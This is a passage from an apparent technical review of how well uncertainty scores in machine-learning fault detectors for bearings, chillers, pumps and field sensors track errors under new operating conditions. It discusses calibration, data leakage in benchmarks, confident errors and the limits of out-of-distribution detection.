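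Directly checking whether the guarantee for faults still holds requires labelled faults from the new conditions. Suppose a detector calibrated for a 5% miss rate now misses 20% of faults at a new load. It would still have an 11% chance of catching the first ten faults there, so ten successes would be weak evidence that the guarantee still holds. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5% takes 59 faults without a miss. Setting a new cut-off that limits misses to 5% on average takes only 19 faults, so a plant could recalibrate the detector well before it could verify the old guarantee.

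## Whether the scores follow errors when conditions change

A plant that has no labelled faults from a new operating condition cannot recalibrate its detector for that condition, so it has to rely on the detector's uncertainty scores to detect that something has changed. Researchers test three different abilities of these scores, but often report one as if it implied the others.

Suppose a pump classifier trained at low load receives recordings from high load. Its uncertainty score detects unfamiliarity if it is higher for the new recordings than for the old ones. The score ranks errors if, among the new recordings, it is higher for wrong verdicts than for correct ones. The classifier stays calibrated if its confidence still matches its accuracy. If the score doubles for every high-load recording, the increase can show that the recordings are unfamiliar, but it doesn't help the operator decide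 which high-load verdicts to reject.

Pooling old and new data hides this difference. For example, suppose a detector makes 10 errors on 1,000 low-load recordings and 500 errors on 1,000 high-load recordings, and its uncertainty score is always 0 at low load and 1 at high load. Within either load, the score ranks errors no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.5. On the pooled data, its AUROC is 0.82 because most of the errors are at high load.

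### New faults on a bearing test rig

Jalayer and colleagues tested four detectors on recordings from Case Western Reserve University's test rig, the most widely used benchmark for bearing faults. The detectors were a Monte Carlo dropout network, a Bayesian network, an ensemble of four identical networks and an ensemble of two architectures. They trained each detector six times, leaving out a different class each time, and counted how many test samples had entropy above the quartile-based threshold.

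| Class left out of training | Monte Carlo dropout | Bayesian network | Identical ensemble | Mixed ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 41.4% | 41.0% | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| Inner race | 81.4% | 98.0% | 94.7% | 95.8% |
| Ball | 54.9% | 47.0% | 98.7% | 93.1% |
| Outer race, centred | 80.1% | 65.4% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Outer race, orthogonal | 81.8% | 74.6% | 77.2% | 100% |
| Outer race, opposite | 88.6% | 96.1% | 97.4% | 99.6% |
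| Average, unseen class | 71.4% | 70.4% | 93.9% | 97.5% |
| Average, familiar classes | 9.0% | 14.9% | 14.6% | 10.3% |

The mixed ensemble flagged far more of the unseen samples than Monte Carlo dropout did but a similar share of the familiar ones, so a stricter threshold does not explain the gap. Network design may explain some of it, since the dropout network had a different design from most of the ensemble members. Some faults were also flagged less often than the averages suggest. Dropout flagged barely half of the unseen ball faults, and the identical ensemble missed more than a fifth of the faults at one position on the outer race.

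Every diagnosis of the unseen class is wrong, so the flag rate is also the share of these wrong diagnoses that the detector flagged. Subtracting it from one does not give the missed detection rate, because the alarm still sounds if the network labels an unseen ball fault as an inner-race fault. The fault goes unnoticed only if the network labels it "normal" without a flag, and the study does not count those cases. The study also gives no accuracy for the familiar classes, so it is unclear whether the 10.3% of familiar samples that the mixed ensemble flagged include its mistakes on those classes.

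### Noise is harder to notice when it is slight

In a second set of tests, the team added noise to 20% of the validation and test samples, using four types (Gaussian, impulse, Rayleigh and Weibull) at three strengths. Strong noise had about three times the power of the signal, medium noise the same power, and slight noise about a third of it. The table averages the published flag rates over the four types, again with the quartile-based threshold.

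| Added noise | Monte Carlo dropout | Bayesian network | Identical ensemble | Mixed ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 74% | 79% | 89% | 94% |
| Medium | 47% | 50% | 76% | 80% |
| Slight | 26% | 25% | 56% | 54% |
| None | 10% | 10% | 19% | 10% |

The ensembles did better at every noise strength but flagged only a little over half of the slightly noisy samples. The weaker methods still separated noisy from clean samples poorly after the threshold was tuned on the same noise. With the F1-based threshold and slight Gaussian noise, dropout flagged 37.8% of the noisy samples and 26.0% of the clean ones.

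The study did not measure the network's accuracy on the noisy recordings, so it is unclear whether the low flagging rates are a problem. The network always misclassifies a recording from an unseen class, but it may still classify a noisy one correctly. If it classified most of the slightly noisy recordings correctly, few of them needed flagging, but if its accuracy had already fallen, the missing flags are dangerous. The noise tests therefore show how well entropy detects unfamiliar inputs, but not how well it ranks errors.

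The scores do not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty either. Jalayer and colleagues attribute epistemic uncertainty to unseen classes and aleatoric uncertainty to noise, but they measure both with total entropy. The training data contained no added noise, so noisy recordings are also unfamiliar to the network.

### Benchmarks that test a bearing the network already knows

The weakest part of the experiment is how the team divided the data. They cut each class's recording into 512-point windows starting every 200 points, so neighbouring windows share 61% of their points. They then randomly assigned 70% of the windows to training. For a familiar class, the chance that at least one of a test window's two neighbours was in the training set is $1-0.3^2$, or 91%.

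The unseen class does not have this problem because none of its windows were in training. The test therefore compares near-copies of the training data with a completely new class, which probably makes familiar samples look more certain than they would in use. On a new bearing with a familiar condition, the share of false flags could be well above 10.3%. The team also tuned the F1-based threshold on the same unseen class, which gives those results a further advantage.

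This is data leakage, in which a test set contains information about the training set that the detector would not have in practice. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* describes how common it is in a sample of 18 bearing papers from 2025. Eight split their data at random and nine split it by operating condition, usually load, so that the same physical bearing appeared in both the training and test sets. The other paper did not explain its split. Nearly all 18 reported scores above 97%. In earlier studies, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to around 40–60% after a move to a stricter split.

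Part of such a drop could come from training on fewer bearings, since some are kept for testing. The 2025 paper ruled this out by training one network and changing only the test set. It reports the AUROC for recognising each fault type, averaged over types, where 50% is chance. The ranges below cover three ways of presenting the signal to the network.

| Source of the recordings | New bearings | Known bearings, new load or severity | Unused parts of the training recordings |
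|---|---|---|---|
| Case Western | 63–64% | 99.8–100% | 100% |
| Paderborn University | 54–77% | 87–92% | 99–100% |
| University of Ottawa | 87–90% | 90–94% | 99.9–100% |

On the Case Western data, the same network that was perfect on known bearings was not much better than chance on new ones. This is an extreme case, because the network was trained on only three recordings, one for each fault type. But in a fuller experiment with twelve faulty bearings in the training data, the network still scored only 75%, while a random forest (an older method that averages many decision trees) scored 85% with features designed by engineers. On the Paderborn bearings, when the miss rate was held at 10%, the best network had a false alarm rate of 24% for inner-race faults and 60% for outer-race faults.

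A small simulation in the paper shows how leakage can make the worse method look better. Each of 48 artificial bearings had three features related to faults and one feature that identified the bearing. No classifier using only the fault features could be more than 90.3% accurate. When the same bearings appeared in both training and test data, logistic regression exceeded that limit by memorising them, and it appeared to be better than a small decision tree. On new bearings, the tree was better if the training data included at least four bearings. Leakage could also reverse a comparison of uncertainty methods, so the ensembles' lead on the Case Western data needs to be confirmed on new bearings.

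None of these experiments measured uncertainty scores. A network that has memorised its training bearings might give every new bearing a high uncertainty score, and the plant would then get many flags after each replacement. It might instead match the new bearing to the most similar one in its training data and give a wrong verdict with low uncertainty. An engineer can test which happens by withholding whole bearings from training and counting flags separately for correct and wrong verdicts.

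### New speeds on new bearings

A detector can still succeed under a stricter split. In *Correcting Domain Shifts in Electric Motor Vibration Data for Unseen Operating Conditions*, Wheat, Habibi and colleagues (2025) tested six bearings in a car's starter-generator, three healthy and three faulty. Each test used a bearing, speed and load that were absent from the training data. With ordinary frequency features, a simple nearest-neighbour classifier was 58% accurate.

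The team then corrected the signal for speed and load before classifying it. The number of readings in each window was

$$N = \operatorname{round}\!\left(\frac{f_s\,d}{f_o}\right),$$

where $f_s$ is the sampling rate, $f_o$ the rotation frequency and $d = 4$ the number of rotations per window. At 48,000 readings a second, a window has 5,760 readings at 2,000 revolutions per minute and 3,840 at 3,000. Vibrations tied to the rotation then appear at the same place in the spectrum at every speed. A regression fitted to healthy data removed the effect of speed and load on the strength of the vibration. Accuracy rose to 94%.

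This 94% means the classifier was entirely right in 17 of the 18 combinations of bearing and speed and entirely wrong in the other, a healthy bearing at 3,000 revolutions per minute.

Wheat and colleagues also measured how often a classifier confused the new recordings with training recordings of the same health state. It did so 6% of the time for the failed combination and at least 35% of the time for the other 17, so this measure of unfamiliarity distinguished the one failure from the rest. But one failure is weak evidence, and the calculation used the bearing's true health state, which a plant would not know. The result also depends on the new speeds lying between speeds in the training data and away from any resonance.

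### Ranking survives longer than calibration

The bearing tests compare familiar with unfamiliar data in one step. Lawal and colleagues increased the shift in stages and checked predictions against true values. Their seven engineering datasets cover concrete strength, building heating load, power plant output, yacht hull resistance, wear in a ship's gas turbine, remaining aircraft engine life and air-quality sensor readings. They compared twelve methods that give 95% prediction intervals, including some that don't use neural networks.

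At the lowest stage, training and test data came from the same conditions. At the soft stage, the test data leaned towards one end of a variable such as temperature but still overlapped with the training data. At the hard stage, five datasets required extrapolation. For example, the power plant models trained on the coolest three quarters of the hours and predicted the hottest quarter. The other two hard shifts were a new type of engine fault and a sensor's first winter.

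| Method | Coverage, same conditions | Coverage, soft shift | Soft shift, worst subgroup | Coverage, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% |
| Bayesian network | 96% | 90% | 81% | 54% |
| Split conformal | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% |

The last method builds on a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. All five methods look equally good when conditions stay the same. Under soft shift, the averages remain respectable, but coverage in the worst subgroup drops by up to 17 percentage points from the first column. On three of the datasets, the subgroups were ranges of the shifting variable, so coverage was usually worst where the new data lay furthest from the old. Under hard shift, every method that always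 gave an interval had coverage well below 95%.

Under hard shift, the deep ensemble still ranked its errors fairly well. The rank correlation between interval width and error size had a median of 0.65 across the datasets, where 1 would mean that wider intervals always went with larger errors. However, the intervals were still too narrow. If the errors were normally distributed, 60% coverage would mean that their true spread was about 2.3 times the predicted spread. A residual detector using these intervals would raise false alarms on 40% of healthy readings, although the widths could still help an operator decide which readings to check first.

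A few labelled measurements from the new condition might be enough to correct the scale. Lawal and colleagues did not test this, or whether a correction learned from the old data would work in the new condition. Correcting the scale could not help methods whose interval widths are only weakly correlated with the errors. Split conformal intervals have the same width everywhere, so the correlation was about zero. For two methods based on decision trees, it was only 0.22–0.23.

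The building data show why tree-based methods extrapolate badly. The models were trained on buildings with up to 25% glazing and predicted the heating load at 40%, where the true average was 25.4 kWh/m². Two tree-based methods predicted 22.8, the same value as at 25% glazing, because a tree's prediction stays constant beyond the last value at which it splits the data. The deep ensemble continued the trend and predicted 24.5. The Gaussian process predicted 21.9 but gave a wider interval. The intervals from every tree-based method contained at most 4% of the true values, with or without conformal calibration, because the calibration used errors from a range where the trees predicted well.

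Wide intervals can also make a method look better than it is. With default settings, the Gaussian process covered every value in the ship turbine data, but its intervals were twice as wide as the whole range of the data. Choosing the settings by their performance on the original conditions lowered its coverage on this dataset to 80% and raised its coverage on the building data from 8% to 48%. Across all methods, an improvement on the original data predicted an improvement under soft shift (a rank correlation of 0.40) but not under hard shift (0.04).

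When the team scored the methods on both interval width and misses, no method was consistently best under hard shift. With seven datasets, the team could have failed to detect a real difference. Averaged over the methods that always gave an interval, coverage was 46% on the five extrapolation datasets and 81% on the other two. That gap is larger than most of the gaps between methods, so an engineer should worry more about how the machine's use will change than about which of these methods to choose.

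### When abstaining stops helping

Uncertainty scores can also become worse at ranking errors when conditions change. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested abstention directly, though on satellite image classification rather than an industrial application. They added artificial cloud, sensor noise and motion blur at five levels to four sets of images and evaluated 16 pretrained networks. Each network abstained on the 10% of images about which it was least confident. As the images got worse, the gain in accuracy from abstaining shrank to zero, and for a few networks abstaining made accuracy slightly worse.

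Some of that decline is arithmetic. If a classifier with accuracy $a$ rejects 10% of the images, and all the rejected images are misclassified, its accuracy on the rest is $a/0.9$. The largest possible gain is therefore 9.3 percentage points at 84% accuracy but only 1.7 points at 15%, however well the scores rank the images.

The team's other measure, which is more informative, averages the error rate over all acceptance rates and subtracts the average for a perfect ranking, so 0 is best. A random ranking scores $-a\ln a$, where $a$ is the accuracy. The last column applies this formula to the average accuracy, so its values are approximate.

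| Cloud | Accuracy | Largest possible gain from abstaining on 10% | Measured excess error | Excess for a random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 9.3 points | 0.038 | 0.15 |
| Level 3 | 34% | 3.8 points | 0.187 | 0.37 |
| Level 5 | 15% | 1.7 points | 0.201 | 0.28 |

The excess was about a quarter of the random value on clear images, half at cloud level 3 and 70% at level 5. Confidence therefore still helped to identify errors under cloud, but much less than on clear images. An abstention limit chosen on clear images would have let through many more errors than planned.

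Calibration failed faster. At level 3, the average calibration error of the networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images was 0.40. Temperature scaling on clear images left it unchanged, since one constant fitted to clear images contains no information about cloud. Picking the network that was best calibrated on clear images would not have avoided the problem either, because the networks' ranking by calibration error on clear images was almost unrelated to their ranking at level 3 (a rank correlation of 0.07).

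Ovadia and colleagues had already reported in 2019 that temperature scaling often fails under moderate shift, as Lehmann and colleagues note.

### What improves calibration under shift

Roschewitz and colleagues looked for remedies in a study of 420 image classifiers across eight tasks, ranging from mammograms to wildlife photographs. The shifts were real, such as a different scanner, hospital or country. The results are therefore more relevant to a change of machine than results from artificially damaged images would be, though none of the tasks involved sensor signals.

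Pretraining on large, general image collections improved calibration on shifted data most consistently. Classifiers fine-tuned from such networks were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, whatever correction the team applied afterwards, and the larger size of the pretrained networks did not explain the difference. For machines, the nearest equivalent would be a network pretrained on signals from many machines. The bearing results are consistent with this, because performance on new bearings rose with the number of different bearings in training, even when the total number of samples stayed the same.

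Ensembles also helped on every task. On shifted data, applying temperature scaling to each member before averaging worked better than applying it to the finished ensemble, though it often worked worse on familiar data.

For a single network, the most effective correction was to add some irrelevant images to the calibration set. Photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the ordinary calibration images, improved calibration under shift even for medical scans. They may make the correction lower confidence on anything unusual, or simply lower it overall. The second possibility would explain why calibration on familiar images often got worse. The same method tended to harm ensembles. It may not work for vibration data, but it would be easy to try with recordings from an unrelated machine.

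Lehmann and colleagues were less positive about ensembles, which only partly reduced the calibration error at level 3 and sometimes increased it at level 5. Their ensemble consisted of five final layers on one frozen network, so every member received the same features. Roschewitz and colleagues combined three separately trained classifiers, which can disagree more. But they measured calibration rather than the ranking of errors, so their remedies may not improve abstention.

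Lehmann's team also tried replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process. This roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108. A plant that spends most of the year in familiar conditions would get more reliable probabilities in rare conditions but less reliable ones the rest of the time.

### Evidence from equipment in service

Field data can contain changes that no experimenter thought to create, as the air-quality data in the benchmark by Lawal and colleagues show. A low-cost device stood beside a certified analyser on a road in Italy from March 2004 to April 2005. The models learned to convert the device's signals into carbon monoxide concentrations, using only data from before 1 December 2004.

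On held-out hours from the training period, coverage was 93–97%. From December to March, it was 77–84% for the deep ensemble and 69–74% for the Gaussian process, which had been among the best methods under extrapolation. Coverage was low from the first month onward, so tests on earlier data would not have revealed the drop.

The change was hardly visible in the inputs, with at most 1.6% of the later readings outside the training range on any one input. But winter weather and sensor ageing had altered what the readings meant. The weighted conformal method did better, abstaining on 68% of the winter readings and covering 95% of the rest, though again without a guarantee.

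Results were more encouraging for the wind turbine that Zgraggen and colleagues monitored. The networks' uncertainty grew enough in their first winter to prevent most false alarms. One difference is that outside temperature was an input to those networks, so cold weather made their inputs visibly different from the training data. This suggests that a detector should receive any variable likely to change the machine's behaviour, even if that variable varies little in the training data.

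The air-quality data, the wind-turbine data and the Stuttgart team's aircraft-engine data each come from a single machine or instrument, and none come from a nuclear or process plant. Only the turbine and engine studies tested fault detectors, and neither had confirmed faults to test them on. The three studies show how prediction errors and false alarms change with the seasons, but they cannot establish how often an uncertainty score would reveal a missed fault across a fleet.

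The table groups the evidence by type of change. "Not measured" in the third column means the study had no uncertainty score or did not compare its score with errors.

| Change | Test | Score that followed errors | How strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fault class | Six withheld classes on one bearing rig (Jalayer and colleagues) | Entropy of a mixed ensemble | Flagged 97.5% of unseen samples and 10.3% of familiar ones, with leakage in the familiar data |
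| Added sensor noise | Four types at three strengths on the same rig (Jalayer and colleagues) | Not measured | Mixed ensemble flagged 94% of strongly noisy and 54% of slightly noisy samples, whether or not the verdicts were wrong |
| New bearing, known fault types | Three bearing datasets (*Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*) | Not measured | Fault recognition fell from near-perfect to an AUROC of 54–90% |
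| New bearing, speed and load | Six bearings on a motor test bench (Wheat and colleagues) | Difference from training data of the same health state | Singled out the only failure in 18 cases |
| Extrapolation, new engine fault or new season | Seven engineering datasets (Lawal and colleagues) | Width of deep-ensemble intervals | Median rank correlation of 0.65 with error size, but only 60% coverage |
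| First winter of a field sensor | One air-quality device (Lawal and colleagues) | Abstention by weighted conformal prediction | Abstained on 68% of readings and covered 95% of the rest, without a guarantee |
| Degraded images (not industrial) | 16 networks on satellite images (Lehmann and colleagues) | Confidence, at mild levels | Benefit of abstaining on 10% fell to zero as the images got worse |

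## Confident errors: faults that uncertainty scores do not reveal

An uncertainty score can usually rank wrong verdicts above correct ones and still be low for some errors. A confident error is a wrong verdict whose score is below the limit for abstaining. In fault detection, the dangerous confident error is a faulty machine reported as healthy, because no alarm sounds and nobody checks the sample. Confident errors have several causes, most of which remain when the engineer adds more networks to the ensemble.

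### Early faults that resemble healthy data

Many faults start small and grow, but training data often contain only healthy machines and severe faults. Jin, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Incipient Building Faults Using Uncertainty Information*, studied this problem using data from a large water-cooled chiller, a machine that cools buildings, with six faults at four levels of severity. They trained networks only on healthy data and the most severe level. At the least severe level, an ordinary network got all six faults wrong, often with high confidence. It classified at least three as healthy, including a refrigerant leak.

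An ensemble can fail in the same way. Suppose pump wear is measured from 0 to 100, and in the training data all healthy pumps are below 10 and all faulty ones are above 80. Five networks might place the boundary between healthy and faulty at 35, 42, 45, 50 and 58, all of which fit the data perfectly. At a wear of 47 the networks disagree, three to two, so the uncertainty score is high. At a wear of 20 all five report a healthy pump, so the score is low even if the pump is faulty.

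*Using Ensemble Classifiers to Detect Incipient Anomalies* (Jin, Tan and colleagues, 2020) tested ensembles of up to 25 members on the same chiller. The team assumed that a person would review the most uncertain "healthy" classifications. Ensembles left fewer faults undetected than single networks did, but disagreement among members was less effective at flagging faults close to healthy data, and some missed faults were not uncertain enough to be reviewed. A simpler score, the distance between the average prediction and the alarm threshold, found more of the missed faults than the variance among members did. Using both scores found hardly any more. The team suggests moving the boundary between "healthy" and "faulty" towards the healthy data, which would cause more false alarms.

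Some evidence suggests that uncertainty can help reveal slight faults. In the first chiller study, Monte Carlo dropout produced a list of possible diagnoses for each fault, including any class whose probability varied a lot between passes. The right fault was on the list in all 12 tests at the two slightest levels. However, the lists had two to four of the seven possible labels, and all six lists for the slightest faults also included "healthy". Using the same chiller data, Jin, Tan and colleagues (2019) found in *Augmenting Monte Carlo Dropout Classification Models with Unsupervised Learning Tasks* that a dropout classifier flagged only half of the samples with the slightest faults, at a threshold that flagged about 6% of healthy samples.

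### A change in an ignored input

An ensemble's uncertainty barely rises when a fault appears only in an input that its members learned to ignore, which Mohammadi and colleagues call a blind spot. Suppose five networks predict a pump's outlet pressure from several readings, including bearing temperature. The temperature varied during training but did not affect the pressure, so the networks learned weights of −0.001, −0.0005, 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 bar per degree for it. If the bearing overheats by 40 °C, their predictions move by at most 0.04 bar. This adds 0.0008 bar² to the epistemic part, which was already 0.02 bar² at a familiar load in the earlier example. The detector therefore reports nothing unusual, although the fault is visible in one of its inputs.

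The result may differ if the temperature never varied in training. Young's formula implies that training then leaves the random starting weights unchanged, so the networks disagree once the temperature changes. But many engineers train with weight decay, which shrinks unused weights towards zero and so reduces the disagreement. Connecting a sensor to the network therefore does not guarantee that the network monitors it. A fixed limit on bearing temperature would catch this fault.

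### Different inputs with the same features

A classifier's features can leave out the signs of a new fault. In a 2019 study, Jin, Tan and colleagues trained a dropout classifier that condensed sixteen chiller readings into four features. When tested on a fault absent from training, too much oil in the chiller, the classifier flagged 13% of the samples, only about twice the rate for healthy ones.

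They trained a second network to use its four features both to classify each sample and, for healthy samples, to reconstruct the original sixteen readings. Reconstruction makes the network less likely to discard information about healthy operation.

| Test samples | Flagged by the dropout classifier | Flagged with reconstruction added |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 6.4% | 5.8% |
| Known faults, slightest level | 50.3% | 61.8% |
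| Known faults, second level | 70.3% | 71.6% |
| Known faults, third level | 89.6% | 92.1% |
| Known faults, severest level | 100% | 100% |
| Excess oil, absent from training | 13.3% | 99.9% |

The jump from 13.3% to 99.9% suggests that the classifier had discarded the evidence of excess oil. A network trained only to reconstruct healthy readings flagged fewer than half of these samples (4.3% in the paper's table, 43.3% in its text), so reconstruction alone was not enough. But this is one fault on one chiller, and the first chiller study left out the excess-oil data because of known limitations. The extra task also helped much less with slight versions of known faults, whose readings really are close to healthy ones.

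### A false correlation shared by every member

Leyva-Vazquez, Rumbaut Rangel and colleagues (2026), in *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection*, found that the healthy recordings in the Case Western bearing data have 48,000 readings a second, while the fault recordings they used have 12,000. A window of 1,024 readings therefore covers 21 milliseconds of a healthy recording and 85 milliseconds of a fault recording. Every classifier in an ensemble could use that difference to separate healthy from faulty bearings without learning anything about bearings.

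Uncertainty scores on the test data would not reveal that a classifier was relying on the difference in sampling rate between healthy and faulty recordings, because the test recordings have the same difference. The team found the flaw by comparing file lengths and published descriptions, then converted the healthy recordings to the lower rate. They did not measure how much any classifier had relied on the difference.

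In Mohammadi and colleagues' simulation of water tanks, one residual kept raising false alarms when a blockage formed after the second tank, a fault to which it should not respond. The epistemic filter did not remove these alarms. The researchers attribute them to the networks having learned a correlation between signals that does not reflect how the tanks work. Such a correlation can also hide a fault if the network predicts a signal from something that usually accompanies it rather than from its cause.

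Agreement between different types of model is also limited evidence that a verdict is correct. Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues combined a random forest, boosted decision trees and logistic regression, none of which are neural networks. They trained them on bearings from Jiangnan University at 600 and 800 revolutions per minute and tested them at 1,000. The combination was 41% accurate, while always answering "healthy" would have been 50% accurate. Among low-entropy verdicts, 63.7% were wrong when the models disagreed and 28.2% were wrong when they agreed. All three models used the same twelve signal features, so they could make the same errors.

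### Defects that a network passed with confidence

Dong and colleagues looked for confident errors by a network that classified photographs of electrical commutators, the rotating contacts in some motors. In the test set from the larger of their two datasets, the network missed 19 of 110 defective parts and correctly accepted 887 of 894 good ones. It classified 17 of the missed parts as good with at least 95% confidence, so rejecting "good" verdicts below that threshold caught only the other two.

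The team's alternative compares two kinds of heatmap, which mark the parts of an image that influenced the network. One kind shows the evidence for a particular verdict, and the other shows everything the network responded to, whatever the verdict. If the network has responded to a defect but still answers "good", the evidence for "defect" should overlap strongly with the general heatmap. The score is

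$$\Delta = \text{overlap}(\text{defect map, general map}) - \text{overlap}(\text{good map, general map}),$$

where overlap is the area that two maps share divided by the area they cover together. The detector flags a part if $\Delta$ exceeds 0.2. A strengthened version first alters each image in two small steps that push it towards the "defect" verdict, so that faint defects stand out.

| Network | Check | Missed defects caught | Good parts flagged | Share of flags that were defects |
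|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Confidence below 0.95 | 2 of 19 | 13 of 887 | 13% |
| Standard | Heatmaps | 10 of 19 | 64 of 887 | 14% |
| Standard | Heatmaps, strengthened | 17 of 19 | 468 of 887 | 4% |
| With an added attention layer | Heatmaps | 10 of 14 | 118 of 881 | 8% |
| With an added attention layer | Heatmaps, strengthened | 14 of 14 | 631 of 881 | 2% |

The last column weakens the case for the heatmaps. The confidence threshold flagged 15 parts and the heatmaps flagged 74, but about one flag in seven was correct for both methods. A stricter confidence threshold would also have flagged more parts and might have caught more defects, but the team tried only 0.95. They also did not test ensembles or Monte Carlo dropout, so it is unknown whether disagreement between predictions would have revealed the same defects.

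The samples are also small. A method that catches 10 of 19 missed defects could have a true catch rate anywhere from 29% to 76%, and one that catches 14 of 14 could still fail on up to 19%. The smaller dataset had only one missed defect, which the heatmaps caught while flagging 21 of 105 good parts. With the strengthened version, a person would have to inspect more than half of all good parts, which may be acceptable for a few critical components but not for a production line.

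### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Some of these errors occurred on familiar-looking data, so a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not have caught them. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that rejecting unfamiliar inputs is only a substitute for the real task of rejecting wrong outputs. A network can also be right about an unfamiliar input. In one of their examples, brightening photographs lowered a network's accuracy from 94% to 80%, so rejecting every brightened photograph would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one.

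To measure the difference, they used the known labels to simulate a perfect detector of unfamiliar images in 54 combinations of dataset and network. When the unfamiliar images came from new classes, the perfect detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors. It caught a smaller share when the images were damaged versions of known classes or deliberate attacks on the network. The team also compared six real detectors, and the ranking depended on which of the two tasks the team used.

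The loss could be much greater on a machine, where unfamiliar inputs are usually rare. Suppose a classifier mislabels 100 of 10,000 familiar recordings and every unfamiliar one. Perfect detection of unfamiliar recordings would catch 99% of the errors if there were 10,000 such recordings, but only half if there were 100.

Guérin and colleagues recommend judging detectors by the wrong outputs they reject. This is the right test where labels exist, but a plant has no labels for conditions it has never recorded. Unfamiliar conditions are also worth detecting when the verdicts happen to be right, because a measured error rate does not apply to them. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Sena Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) combines the two ideas. It proposes counting wrong outputs under every kind of threat that a safety analysis identifies, because a monitor may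 handle sensor noise well and new objects badly. The test would still omit any threats that the analysis overlooked.

### Limits on detecting unfamiliar data

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that a classifier trained only to separate known classes cannot be expected to recognise inputs that belong to none of them. Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved that in several settings no method can learn to do this from known-class data alone, and gave conditions under which it is possible.

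Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that no method works in general, even if familiar and unfamiliar data never overlap. Any finite set of healthy recordings leaves gaps, and a gap between two recorded pressures might belong to healthy operation or to a fault. Because the recordings are the same in both cases, a detector that accepts readings in the gap may miss a fault, and one that rejects them may raise false alarms.

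Detection becomes possible under the extra assumption that every unfamiliar reading is more than a fixed distance $\tau$ from all healthy ones. A detector can then accept any reading within $\tau$ of a recorded healthy one and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar reading, and its false alarms become rarer as the recordings cover more of the healthy range. If that range has a known maximum size, engineers can calculate in advance how many recordings they need for a given accuracy. Garov and Chaudhuri obtain similar results by assuming that the probability density of the data changes smoothly.

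Early faults violate the assumption that faulty readings lie some distance from healthy ones. Seal wear starts at zero, so a pump with a wearing seal at first gives the same readings as a healthy pump. An engineer can choose the smallest fault that the detector must find and check how far it moves the readings, but the claim then covers only faults at least that large. If no sensor responds to a fault, the distance stays at zero however severe the fault becomes.

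### Training on artificial outliers

A common remedy is to train the detector on examples of unfamiliar data, as prior networks do. Real examples are scarce, so Kafunah trains a generative network on normal process data and samples from it in selected ways to produce realistic examples outside the training distribution. Kafunah applies this and related methods to steel plate faults and Scania truck failures, and concludes that the artificial data improve a fault detector's uncertainty estimates.

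As with prior networks, the examples may not resemble the faults that later occur. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) reports that image detectors trained with outliers made by altering ordinary images failed on certain other kinds of unfamiliar image. A pump detector could have the same problem. If its artificial faults all push one reading out of its normal range, it may learn to recognise only out-of-range readings. It could then miss a worn seal, which can leave flow, pressure and motor power each within its normal range and change only the relation between them.

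An engineer can test the method by withholding one known fault type, generating outliers without it, and counting how many of the withheld faults the detector flags. Repeating this for every known fault type shows how well the method generalises from some known faults to others. But faults that nobody anticipated may have been missed because they look different from the known ones or because the sensors barely register them, so the test probably overestimates how many of them the detector would flag.

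### What independent checks add

A check based on physical laws can catch a confident error because it does not depend on what the network learned. For example, a pump's useful power is its flow multiplied by the rise in pressure. At 10 cubic metres an hour and a rise of 12 bar, the useful power is 3.3 kW, so the efficiency is 67% if the motor draws 5 kW. If a worn seal lets water leak back and the flow falls to 8 cubic metres an hour with the same pressure rise and motor power, the efficiency falls to 53%. The flow may also be 8 cubic metres an hour in normal operation at low demand, but the motor would then draw less power. The check needs no examples of worn seals, though errors in the flow, pressure and power measurements limit how small a leak it can find.

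Mohammadi and colleagues use physics in a weaker form. In their example of three connected tanks, 12 equations describe 10 unknown quantities. Because there are more equations than unknowns, sensor readings can contradict the equations, which makes faults detectable. The equations determine which signals enter each residual, but networks learn the relations between those signals from data. The networks can therefore still learn a false correlation, as they did with the blockage after the second tank.

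For bearings, the geometry predicts how often a fault on the outer race produces an impact:

$$f = \frac{n}{2}\,f_s\left(1-\frac{d}{D}\cos\varphi\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of balls, $f_s$ the shaft frequency, $d$ the ball diameter, $D$ the diameter of the circle through the ball centres and $\varphi$ the contact angle. With nine balls, $d/D = 0.2$ and a contact angle of zero, this gives 3.6 impacts per revolution. Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues reached 99.57% accuracy on the Case Western data with only three features based on such frequencies. The approach did not carry over to the Jiangnan data. A likely reason is that each window there covered only 0.21 to 0.34 of a revolution, so a bearing with this geometry would produce about one impact per window, too few to show a rate.

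Redundant sensors protect against sensor failure, which is a different problem. A second pressure gauge can reveal that the first has drifted, unless the same dirty water fouls both. It cannot reveal a cracked impeller that leaves the pressure normal, because both gauges are reading correctly. Sena Ferreira and colleagues make a similar distinction for cameras, where a backup can replace a broken sensor but cannot help a network recognise a pedestrian in unfamiliar clothing.

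A second detector helps to the extent that it fails on different faults. If two detectors miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of faults, and their misses have a correlation of $\rho$, the share that both miss is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)} .$$

Two detectors that each miss 5% of faults would both miss 0.25% of faults if their errors were uncorrelated, but 1.7% if the correlation were 0.3. Some correlation is likely because slight faults are hard for any detector to catch. Counting an alarm from either detector also increases false alarms.

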